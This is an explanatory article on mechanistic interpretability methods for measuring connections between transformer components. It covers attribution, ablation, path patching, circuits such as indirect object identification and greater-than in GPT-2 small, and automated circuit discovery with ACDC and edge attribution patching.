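# Interaction-level analysis of transformer circuits: measuring the connections between components

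## What do measurements of single components leave out?

Interaction-level analysis of transformer circuits is a set of methods for measuring what passes between the internal parts of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Most measurements in that field score each part of a model separately, by how much it adds to an output or how much the output changes without it. These scores are easy to compute and often useful, but two models can have identical scores and still differ in how their parts are connected.

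### The transformer as a sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit relative to the others means a more probable token. The description of this computation that most circuit work uses comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Each later part of the model reads the vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds its own output vector back in. The stream does no processing of its own, so at any depth it is just a running sum:

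r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here e is the embedding and each c is the output of one component, either an attention head or an MLP layer. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model on which researchers tried out many of these methods, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 components.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (the entries are the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. Attention heads move information between positions, and each has three inputs. From the stream at the current position the head computes a query. From the current position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. The match between the query and each key, after scaling and a softmax, gives a set of attention weights A that sum to one,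 and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum

h(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · x(j) V O

where x(j) is the stream at position j as the head reads it, V is the value matrix and O the matrix that maps the result back into the stream. The query and key branches therefore determine which positions the head draws on, and the value branch determines what it copies from them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, which is why Elhage and colleagues could treat each head as a unit of its own.

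A normalisation step rescales the stream before each component reads it, and once more before the output. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. After the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction per vocabulary token, turns the stream into logits. Each token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's direction.

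### Three kinds of score

Because the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit almost splits into one term per component. The final normalisation stands in the way, since its divisor depends on all the components together. Direct logit attribution gets round this by holding the divisor at the value it had in the ordinary run:

DLA(c) = [γ ⊙ (c − c̄) / σ] · u

In this formula, c̄ is the mean of the entries of c, γ is the normalisation's learned gain, applied entry by entry, σ is the standard deviation of the complete final stream, and u is the unembedding direction of the token in question. The contributions of the embedding and all components, plus a constant for the biases, sum exactly to the logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also gives a version for comparing two tokens, in which u is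 the difference between their unembedding directions.

Holding σ fixed introduces error into the attributions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the attribution of each attention head in GPT-2 small with the head's actual direct effect, measured by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed by about 49% of the average size of the effect. The difference was zero in a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm.

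Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, its mean output over many inputs, or its output on another prompt, then runs the rest of the model. Every later component recomputes from the changed residual stream, so the resulting change in the logit is a total effect, which includes both the component's direct contribution to the output and its effects through other components. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct contribution.

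Activation patching is related to ablation but more controlled. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with an example from factual recall, in which the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the counterfactual prompt is "The Louvre is in". The prompts have the same grammar and call for the same kind of answer, but name different landmarks. An experimenter stores the activations from one prompt and writes one of them into a run on the other. Noising puts a counterfactual activation into the clean run, and a drop in performance indicates that the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the counterfactual run, and if the clean answer returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

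Noising (patching a corrupted value into a clean run) and denoising (patching a clean value into a corrupted run) can identify different components. In a hypothetical circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects all the upstream computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, adds that a clean value may not fit the counterfactual context it is patched into, and that several redundant circuits may support one behaviour. It recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching (which replaces values only along chosen connections) and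 controls that patch unrelated states.

### Routes that cancel

Take a model so small that normalisation can be left out. Component a outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. It adds 2a to the logit, and it also feeds a later component b, whose output −2a goes into the logit as well:

logit = 2a + b, where b = −2a

On the clean prompt, the logit is 2 − 2 = 0, and direct attribution gives +2 for a and −2 for b. If a is set to zero, b recomputes to zero too, so the logit doesn't change and the ablation score of a is 0. The denoising score is also 0, because putting a = 1 into the counterfactual run adds 2 to the logit directly and subtracts 2 through b.

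Neither score is mistaken. The +2 is the direct effect of a, the 0 is its total effect, and the gap between them comes from a second route, through b, that is worth −2. With two components one can work this out from the scores. With three it is already impossible. Let a third component c add its output to the logit too, and consider two wirings. In one, b reads a and outputs −2a, while c reads the input token directly and outputs −2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. In the other, b and c have swapped jobs. The clean logit is −2 either way, and every single-component score comes out the same under both wirings:

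| Score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution on the clean prompt | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Fall in the clean logit when the component is set to zero, or to its counterfactual value | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Rise in the counterfactual logit when the component gets its clean value | 0 | −2 | −2 |

(A fall of −2 is a rise of 2.) The table doesn't show whether a feeds b or c. An experimenter could find out by removing two components together, or by recording b and c in a run without a, but both methods already measure what passes between components.

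*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes something close to the toy model in a four-layer language model. The output of one first-layer head stayed almost intact in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote the opposite vector and removed about 91% of it. To check that these six were responding to the early head, the researchers subtracted its output from their value inputs and left the rest of the stream unchanged. With this change, 0.91 of the early head's output remained in the stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 0.12 in the ordinary run.

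Direct attribution is misleading in such a case. Janiak and colleagues wrote prompts whose natural next word lay along the early head's output direction. One was a sentence about a cupboard that ends "either on the top or on the", where the model predicts "bottom". According to attribution, the head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". It still appeared to do so when it received unrelated text as its input, so it cannot have been using the sentence to arrive at the word. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and make no broader claim.

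Large opposing contributions were common in the eighteen models studied in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint. Oskin applied direct attribution to single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, which are smaller units than heads and layers. The contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. This does not show that the opposing units feed into one another, since unrelated units can also cancel. A removal test in the same preprint gives more direct evidence of interaction. In a model of GPT-2 small's size, removing the 4, 16 or 64 units with the largest contributions lowered the logit by only 42 to 50% of the sum of those contributions. The remaining units computed something different once the others were gone, which offset the rest of the expected drop.

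Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, repeated their attributions for neurons in GPT-2 small by patching the neurons' direct paths to the output, and found the same pattern with different magnitudes. This gives some support to the fixed normalisation, and it is compatible with the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured, because a pattern can survive when the magnitudes are wrong. But both methods measure only the direct effect, so their agreement is not evidence about effects that pass through other components.

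### A head that writes only a query

A component can also have a large effect on the output while contributing nothing to it directly. Suppose a later head h divides its attention between two earlier positions. Copying from position 1 adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and copying from position 2 subtracts 4. An earlier head p writes a vector at the current position that h's query matrix uses. This vector is orthogonal to the answer's unembedding direction, so p adds nothing to the logit directly. With p in place, h puts nearly all its attention on position 1 and adds about 4. Without p, the query is zero, so h attends equally to both positions and adds ½ · 4 − ½ · 4 = 0.

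The direct attribution of p is 0 and that of h is 4, and removing either one lowers the output by 4. Unlike attribution, ablation shows that p is needed, but it does not show what p is needed for. The four numbers would be the same if p wrote a tag at position 1 that h used as a key, or if h always attended to position 1 and p supplied the content that h copied from there through its value branch. Ablating p at one token position at a time narrows this down, because queries come from the current position while keys and values come from the positions the head attends to. Telling keys from values still requires inspecting the attention weights of h. In a real model, ablating p would also affect the many other components that read its output.

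These examples show that a list of component scores cannot determine which component feeds which, which branch the signal enters through, or whether the routes from a component to the output reinforce or cancel each other. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a version of this problem that comes up in practice. Component A may affect an output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and boosts or dampens the result. Patching whole components gives the same measurement in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the connection between A and the output.

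### Building a circuit from a ranking

Someone who only wants to know which components matter for a behaviour could try ranking them by score and keeping the highest, without measuring connections. The usual test of such a selection is faithfulness. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that someone claims is responsible for one behaviour. It is faithful to the extent that the model still shows the behaviour when the values of everything outside the circuit are replaced.

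van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, ran this test on a transformer for symbolic regression, a model that takes in numerical data and writes out a formula that fits them. They wanted the components of its encoder that lead it to write "sin". For each component they put in its mean output over 1,000 equations and noted how far the score of "sin" moved. They then replaced all the components at once and restored them one by one, beginning with the highest scorer. The first fifty brought no improvement. Nearly the whole encoder had to be back in place before the selection counted as faithful, which in this study meant staying within ten percentage points of the full model's accuracy. A search that tested whole sets of components, with the same kind of replacement values, found 57 that were enough to put "sin" among the model's top three candidates every time, as the full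 model does.

van Breda and Acar call their ranking direct logit attribution, but it is a ranking by single ablations and involves no projection onto an unembedding direction. Their result therefore counts against removing components one at a time. Nor were small circuits there to be found in this model, since the ones the search returned took up between 40 and 78% of the components.

Oskin ran a comparable test of attribution by projection. He kept the eight highest-contributing units at a position, set every other unit there to zero and let the eight recompute. They reproduced the model's token in 7% of cases, while eight random units never did. For most predictions, some set of about eight units does reproduce the token, but Oskin's search finds these sets by checking candidates against the known answer, so their success is expected. The way the search repairs a failed set is more informative,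 because it relies on a dependence between units that a list of contributions doesn't record. The search looks for a member that delivers less than it does in the intact model because the units that drive it were set to zero, then restores those units. The same dependence may well explain van Breda and Acar's result with fifty restored components, each of which was reading from a stream still full of averages, although they did not test this.

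### Two meanings of "interaction"

The word "interaction" has two meanings in the literature. Ferrando and colleagues write that finding a circuit requires identifying the important interactions between components, by which they mean the links that carry one component's output into another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the verb "interact" in the same way. In the older statistical sense, two factors interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

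The term for the link is connection, or edge: one component's output enters a later component's input with no component in between. A chain of connections that ends at the output is a route. "Interaction effect" keeps the statistical sense only. If E(c) is the change in the output on removing c, and E(c, d) the change on removing both c and d, then

interaction effect = E(c, d) − E(c) − E(d)

Two components can have an interaction effect even if they are not connected. Suppose neither component reads the other's output, and the final output is 1 when at least one of them is active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the final output by 1. The interaction effect is the change from removing both minus the changes from removing each alone, which is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. Backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables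 another head, produce effects of this kind in real models.

A connection can also keep the effects of removals from adding up, even when every operation is addition. In the model with logit = 2a + b, removing a doesn't change the logit, removing b raises it by 2, and removing both leaves it at 0, because removing a already sets b to 0. An interaction effect between two components can therefore occur with or without a connection between them, and determining whether there is one requires testing the connection itself.

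## How can one connection be tested on its own?

Testing a connection requires changing what one component receives from another without changing the rest of its input. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, a method for doing this, to find out how attention heads in GPT-2 small work together on one grammatical task. *The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained in different languages, calls path patching the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability.

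### The procedure

Path patching needs a clean prompt, a counterfactual prompt, a sender s and a receiver r that comes later in the model. It then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Hold the components between s and r at their clean values, and store the input that r now gets.
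3. Run the clean prompt once more, with the sender back at its clean value, and give r the stored input. Let everything after r recompute.
4. Compare the model's output with its ordinary output on the clean prompt.

Holding the intermediate components fixed in step 2 stops the change from reaching r through them. Restoring the sender in step 3 ensures that the other components that read from it still get the clean value.

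This works because the residual stream is a sum. The receiver's input x(r) contains the sender's output as one separate term, so the input that step 2 produces is

x′(r) = x(r) − s(clean) + s(counterfactual)

Path patching can exchange a single term because the input to r is a sum. There would be no separate term to exchange if each layer transformed the whole output of the layer before it. The normalisation before r acts on the new sum, so its divisor can change too. This avoids the fixed divisor that makes direct logit attribution inaccurate.

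If the receiver is an attention head, an experimenter can give the edited stream to one of its query, key and value branches and the clean stream to the other two, so one sender can have three connections to the same head. In the earlier example, head p writes only a query, and removing it lowers the output by 4. Setting p's contribution to zero in the query branch of h also lowers the output by 4, while doing so in the key or value branch changes nothing.

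The toy model with cancelling routes shows what the procedure measures. In this model, logit = 2a + b and b = −2a, with a = 1 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

| Where a takes its counterfactual value | Logit |
|---|---|
| nowhere (the clean run) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| only in the direct connection to the logit | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| only in the input of b | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| in both | 0 + 0 = 0 |

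The two middle rows show the effect of each route separately, +2 for the direct connection and −2 for the one through b. Patching single connections also shows whether b or c reads a in the version with a third component c. If b reads a, patching a into b raises the logit by 2 and patching a into c does nothing. If c reads a, the results are reversed.

Wang and colleagues freeze only the attention heads in step 2 and let the MLP layers recompute. Their "direct" effect of one head on another therefore includes any routes through the MLP layers in between, so it is not always the strength of a single connection. For example, if b in the toy model were an MLP layer, the effect of a on the logit would be 0 with their method and 2 with every component frozen.

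### Tracing a circuit back from the output

*Interpretability in the Wild* studies indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. For each counterfactual prompt, they kept the template but used three unrelated names. This preserves the sentence structure, but no name is repeated, so nothing indicates which name should come next.

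They began at the logits. For each of the 144 heads, they patched the path from that head to the final residual stream at the last token. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

*The Same But Different* points out that path patching alone only identifies which heads are important. Wang and colleagues used attention weights and the heads' matrices to work out what the heads do. The three helpful heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To see what these heads would write if they attended fully to a name, Wang and colleagues passed the stream at that name through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average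 head. They called the three heads Name Mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend in the same way but write the opposite of the name they read. Wang and colleagues call these Negative Name Movers and speculate that they limit the model's loss when it is wrong.

A Name Mover would copy "John" just as readily as "Mary", so something must direct it to "Mary". The researchers tested only the query branch at this step, reasoning that the values seemed to only copy and that the key at "Mary", so early in the sentence, probably held little information about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) affected the output through the Name Movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four at once, the Name Movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". In the ordinary run, then, these heads steer attention away from the repeated subject, which is why they are called S-Inhibition heads.

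A further experiment patched the complete outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads and separated two signals in them: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name, and reversing both gave −3.16. The position signal had the larger effect, so the heads mostly send information about where the repeated name first occurred.

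From the last token, the S-Inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" rather than the first, with an average weight of 0.51, so an earlier head must have written the position of the first "John" there. Patching heads at the second "John" into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified two pairs of heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues call Duplicate Token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token just after the first "John", which is how Induction heads behave.

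An Induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. In the example, a Previous Token head records at "went" that the previous token was "John". At the second "John", the Induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "went". Normally it would then raise the logit of "went", because what followed "John" once may follow it again. In this circuit, its output instead signals the position of the first "John". Patching into the Induction heads' keys at "went" identified two Previous Token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Patching into their queries found nothing significant.

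Three more heads with blurrier attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affected the S-Inhibition heads through their keys. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also had an effect through the keys, with the opposite sign to their effect through the values. The sign of a sender's influence on a receiver can therefore depend on whether it acts through the keys or the values, and patching the receiver's whole input would show only the net effect.

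| Role | Heads | Where their effect enters | Logit difference when the circuit loses the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | logits | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | logits, with reversed sign | 4.07 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | queries of the Name Movers | 0.24 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | values and keys of the S-Inhibition heads | 0.60 |
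| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | values and keys of the S-Inhibition heads | 0.97 |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | keys of the Induction heads | 1.31 |

The last column comes from ablating heads inside the circuit. Ablating all three Name Movers does less damage than ablating the heads that steer them, because eight backup heads take over the copying. The circuit has 26 heads, including those eight. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its mean over counterfactual prompts, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%.

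That figure supports the choice of heads more than the connections between them. During the test, the 26 heads keep all their links to one another and every MLP layer runs as usual, so the figure would be the same if the circuit's arrows were drawn differently. The evidence for the connections is the patching that found them. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLP layers do, and knocking out all of them except the first changed the logit difference to −1.1.

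Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of this mechanism. If the model finds the answer by detecting duplicates, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have come up with these sentences without knowing the circuit.

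### Testing many routes together

A test of the arrows has to control which input each route carries. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to do this. Take a network with two layers f and g, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

output = g(f(x) + x) + f(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. Giving each occurrence its own label turns the same network into a function of four inputs:

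output = g(f(x₃) + x₂) + f(x₁) + x₀

A hypothesis is now a list of the routes that matter. The experimenter feeds the clean prompt to the routes on the list and the counterfactual prompt to all the others. If the list is right, the output should stay where it was. The average unexplained effect is the mean distance between this output and the ordinary one, and the average total effect is the same distance when every route gets the counterfactual. From these comes a score:

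proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of Induction heads in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. According to that account, an Induction head's query and value depend only on the token at the position they come from, and its key depends only on the Previous Token head. They scored the account using the model's loss on ordinary web text. A score of 0% means the loss is as bad as when the Induction heads are ignored, and 100% means the loss is the same as the original model's on every token.

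The account scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when the current token could also arrive through the other first-layer heads, and then to 55.2% when matches could cover three tokens instead of one. The remaining errors suggested that one of the two induction heads also does something simpler, copying words that have already appeared regardless of what came before them. Adding routes for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. In this model, the textbook mechanism was present but explained less than a third of what the two heads did.

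A high score can also be ambiguous. In the toy model, the hypothesis that neither of a's two routes matters gets full marks because the routes cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept this result because the two routes together have no effect on the prompts tested. To preserve such cancellations, they give all unimportant routes the same counterfactual prompt. If the direct route carried a = 0 while the route through b carried a = ½ from a different prompt, the logit would be 0 − 1 = −1 and the routes would no longer cancel. The score also measures only whether a set of routes is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If several identical parts of a model decide an output by majority vote, any set that includes a majority of them fully explains the output, even if it leaves out the rest.

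### A chain that runs through MLP layers

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* applies the route-based method to a circuit that relies heavily on MLP layers. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 32 is a correct continuation. The performance measure is the total probability of correct years minus that of incorrect years, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7%. In the counterfactual prompts, the first year ends in 01, so a component that normally favours years after the first will favour everything from 02 upwards, including wrong answers.

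Here the researchers treated MLP layers as senders and receivers. They patched each component's direct connection to the logits and found that MLP layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 mattered most. An MLP layer processes only the information at its own position, so another component has to move the starting year there. MLP 11 depended mostly on the three MLP layers before it. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so the researchers patched both paths at once to test its inputs. MLP 10 also relied on earlier MLP layers. Attention heads became important at the earlier layers, where MLP 9 depended on head 9.1 and MLP 8 on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

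The heads attend from the end of the sentence to the starting year and write that year into the residual stream. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10, projected onto the vocabulary, favour later years. If the researchers had let MLP layers recompute between sender and receiver, as Wang and colleagues did, the measured effect of these heads on the logits would have included everything that passed through MLPs 8 to 11, and the test would not have revealed the chain from heads to MLPs to logits.

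Their final test does check the connections. They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt everywhere except along the circuit's routes, which carried the clean prompt. Performance was 72.7%, about nine tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the inputs, so that only the circuit's routes carried the counterfactual prompt, performance fell to −36.6%. The test is harder than the one that gave 87% for IOI, because MLP layers inside the circuit also receive misleading input from every component outside it.

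### When the connection carries nothing

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) follows the IOI task through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. Early in training, these models do worse than chance at choosing between the two names, and the 160-million-parameter model's accuracy falls to 31.7%. Dahiya and Blondin attribute this to heads that copy the repeated name before another head has learned to suppress it.

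As part of their evidence, they patched a single branch, replacing the copying heads' value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name with vectors from a prompt that had a different name there. The heads then promoted the substituted name instead. This patch covers everything that enters through the value branch, whichever component it came from. To test suppression, they copied the suppressing head's weights from the end of training into the early checkpoint. This closed 35 to 68% of the gap in logit difference, depending on model size.

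They then asked what the fully trained suppressing head depends on. They replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output on a matched prompt in which no name is repeated, and recomputed the rest of the model. The head's attention to the second mention of the name fell in all three models. To isolate the direct connection, they took the difference between the first MLP layer's outputs on the two prompts and added only this difference to the head's input.

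| Model | Attention to the second mention, before and after replacing the first MLP layer's output | Share of the attention effect carried by the direct connection | Share of the effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0 | 0.060% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.34 → 0.16 | 0 | −0.013% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0 | 0.009% |

The zeros are evidence against the late head reading the first layer's output directly from the residual stream. The head still depends on that layer, as the fall in attention shows. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the layer influences the head through intermediate components, but they do not identify them. Doing so would require further patches with the intermediate components as receivers.

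A null result also applies only to the change that was tested. If either of two connections is enough to keep a head's attention on a word, patching them one at a time will show no effect for either. A null result therefore shows that the connection is not needed while all the others stay clean, but it may still carry information.

The result also depends on which position and which branch are edited. In Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP layer's output at a position depends only on the token there. The two prompts differ only in the name at the second mention, so the difference Dahiya and Blondin added must be zero at the last token, where the suppressing head forms its query. They justify the procedure by what the query input contains. If they edited only the query, the architecture guarantees zero effect, and the direct connection into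 the head's keys at the second mention remains untested.

### What it costs

Testing each connection separately takes one patched run per prompt pair. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 connections, counting the embedding as a sender, the logits as a receiver and the three branches of each head separately. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 prompt pairs, so testing every connection their way would take about 6.5 million patched runs. Tracing backwards avoids most of these runs, because each round tests all the heads against one small group of receivers. But it tests only the inputs to heads that an earlier round selected, and a head with a weak effect on many receivers may never be selected. Automated searches and fast approximations aim to cover the whole graph instead.

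The results also depend on the design of the counterfactual prompt, since the test can't detect any information the two prompts share. Choosing which components to freeze needs equal care, as the MLP layers in the IOI and greater-than studies show. Two papers can report different quantities as the "direct effect" of the same head.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by discarding heads before patching starts. Its method, Accelerated Path Patching, scores each head by the size of its weights times the difference between its activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts. A head whose activations are similar on both prompts scores near zero. An automated form of path patching then tests the heads selected by this score, together with those kept by an ordinary pruning method, and adds a head to the circuit if its effect is far enough above the average.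 On five tasks and four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, the pruning removed 56% of the search space on average and reduced the computation needed for the search by 60 to 93%.

Pruning could not replace the patching. On GPT-2 small, Andersen and colleagues pruned until the remaining heads performed as well as the circuits that path patching had found. The remaining sets were larger than the circuits but included only 86% of the circuits' heads on average. Combining two pruning methods lowers the risk of losing a head, but the patching never tests a head that both methods discard. A pruning score, like a ranking of single components, also ignores how heads work together, as Andersen and colleagues note. They also leave MLP layers out of the patching, so their circuit for Greater-than, one of their five tasks, cannot show the chain through MLPs 8 to 11.

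## How are thousands of connections scored at once?

In a transformer every component can read from every earlier one, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer l (counting from zero) can read from the embedding and the thirteen components of each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13l possible senders. Across twelve layers of twelve heads, that gives 10,440 connections into heads. An MLP layer also reads the twelve heads of its own layer, so the MLP layers have 1,014 incoming connections. The logits have 157, bringing the total to 11,611. Counting the query, key and value branches separately triples the connections into heads and raises the total to 32,491, which makes exhaustive path patching very slow. Faster methods either automate the patching and discard connections along the way, or replace most of the patching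 with gradients.

### Pruning backwards from the output

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with all the connections in place and visits the receivers in order, from the logits back towards the embedding. At each receiver it takes the incoming connections one by one:

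1. Cut the connection, so that it carries the sender's counterfactual output.
2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions now lie from those of the full model.
3. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection cut for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. A higher τ leaves a smaller circuit. Because the cuts accumulate, each test measures what a connection adds to the remaining circuit, so the result can depend on the order of the tests, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

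On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they included all five types of component in the manual circuit. The IOI circuit ACDC found was less complete because it lacked the Negative Name Movers. When the metric is logit difference, cutting those heads improves the score, so the score never drops enough to reach the threshold for keeping them. KL divergence measures change in either direction, but even with that metric, ACDC kept the heads only at very small thresholds.

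The replacement values also affected the results. Two of the test models were tiny transformers that a compiler had built to run specific algorithms, so their correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when the replacements were counterfactual activations, but recovered both circuits perfectly when they were zeros.

### One gradient for all senders

ACDC still needs about one run per connection. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed estimating the effects from gradients instead. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies this idea in a circuit search method called edge attribution patching (EAP).

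Patching the connection from sender s to receiver r shifts the receiver's input x(r) by a known vector:

δ = s(counterfactual) − s(clean)

Let M be the metric, for example the logit difference. If the shift is small, the change in M is close to the shift times the slope of M at the clean point:

M(x(r) + δ) − M(x(r)) ≈ δ · ∂M/∂x(r)

The gradient ∂M/∂x(r) measures how fast M changes with each entry of the receiver's input, through all the routes from r to the output. Every sender to r shares this gradient, because the receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, and the derivative with respect to one term of a sum equals the derivative with respect to the whole sum. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces this gradient for every receiver in the model.

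EAP therefore runs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass from the clean run. In GPT-2 small, these passes give 157 output differences, one per sender, and 445 gradients, one for each head branch, each MLP layer and the logits. Each of the 32,491 scores is the dot product of one difference and one gradient, summed over token positions.

This estimate is exact in the toy model with logit = 2a + b and b = −2a because the model is linear. Patching changes a by −1. The slope of the logit is 2 along the direct connection and −2 at the input of b. Multiplying each slope by −1 gives scores of −2 and +2, the same scores as path patching.

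To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues sort the connections by absolute score and keep the top k. Using the absolute value retains components that work against the answer. On IOI, connections from the Negative Name Movers have mostly positive scores, while those from the Name Movers have mostly negative ones. EAP recovered circuits from earlier manual studies better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. However, Conmy and colleagues warn that these reference circuits probably include superfluous connections and lack some important ones.

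### When the slope misleads

The approximation assumes that the slope at the clean point holds throughout the shift. For example, a receiver might compute ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and feed its output directly into the logit. On the clean prompt, x is 1, and patching one connection shifts x by −3, to −2.

| Method | Slope | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | not used | ReLU(−2) − ReLU(1) = −1 |
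| Gradient at the clean point | 1 | 1 · (−3) = −3 |
| Gradient at the patched point | 0 | 0 · (−3) = 0 |
| Average gradient along the line from 1 to −2 | 1/3 | 1/3 · (−3) = −1 |

The slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average gives the exact answer. Reversing the prompts produces a worse error. If x is −2 on the clean prompt and patching raises it to 1, the clean gradient is 0, so the connection gets a score of 0 although it changes the logit by 1.

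*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed EAP-IG to deal with such zero gradients. It adapts integrated gradients, an older technique that attributes an output to input tokens and also extends to whole routes. EAP-IG mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in m proportions, runs the model on each mixture, and averages the gradient at each receiver over these runs. The rest of the score stays the same. Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient. In the ReLU example, five evenly spaced points from −1.4 to 1 give an average slope of 2/5 and an estimate of −1.2.

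Averaging the slope along the line gives an exact score when only the patched connection changes, but mixing the embeddings changes everything at once. Suppose a second sender would shift the same x by +6. Then x goes from 1 on the clean prompt to 1 − 3 + 6 = 4 on the counterfactual. The slope is 1 throughout that range, so if x moves steadily, the first connection again scores −3, even though patching it alone still changes the logit by −1. EAP-IG therefore estimates a connection's share of a joint change, which can differ from the effect of patching it alone.

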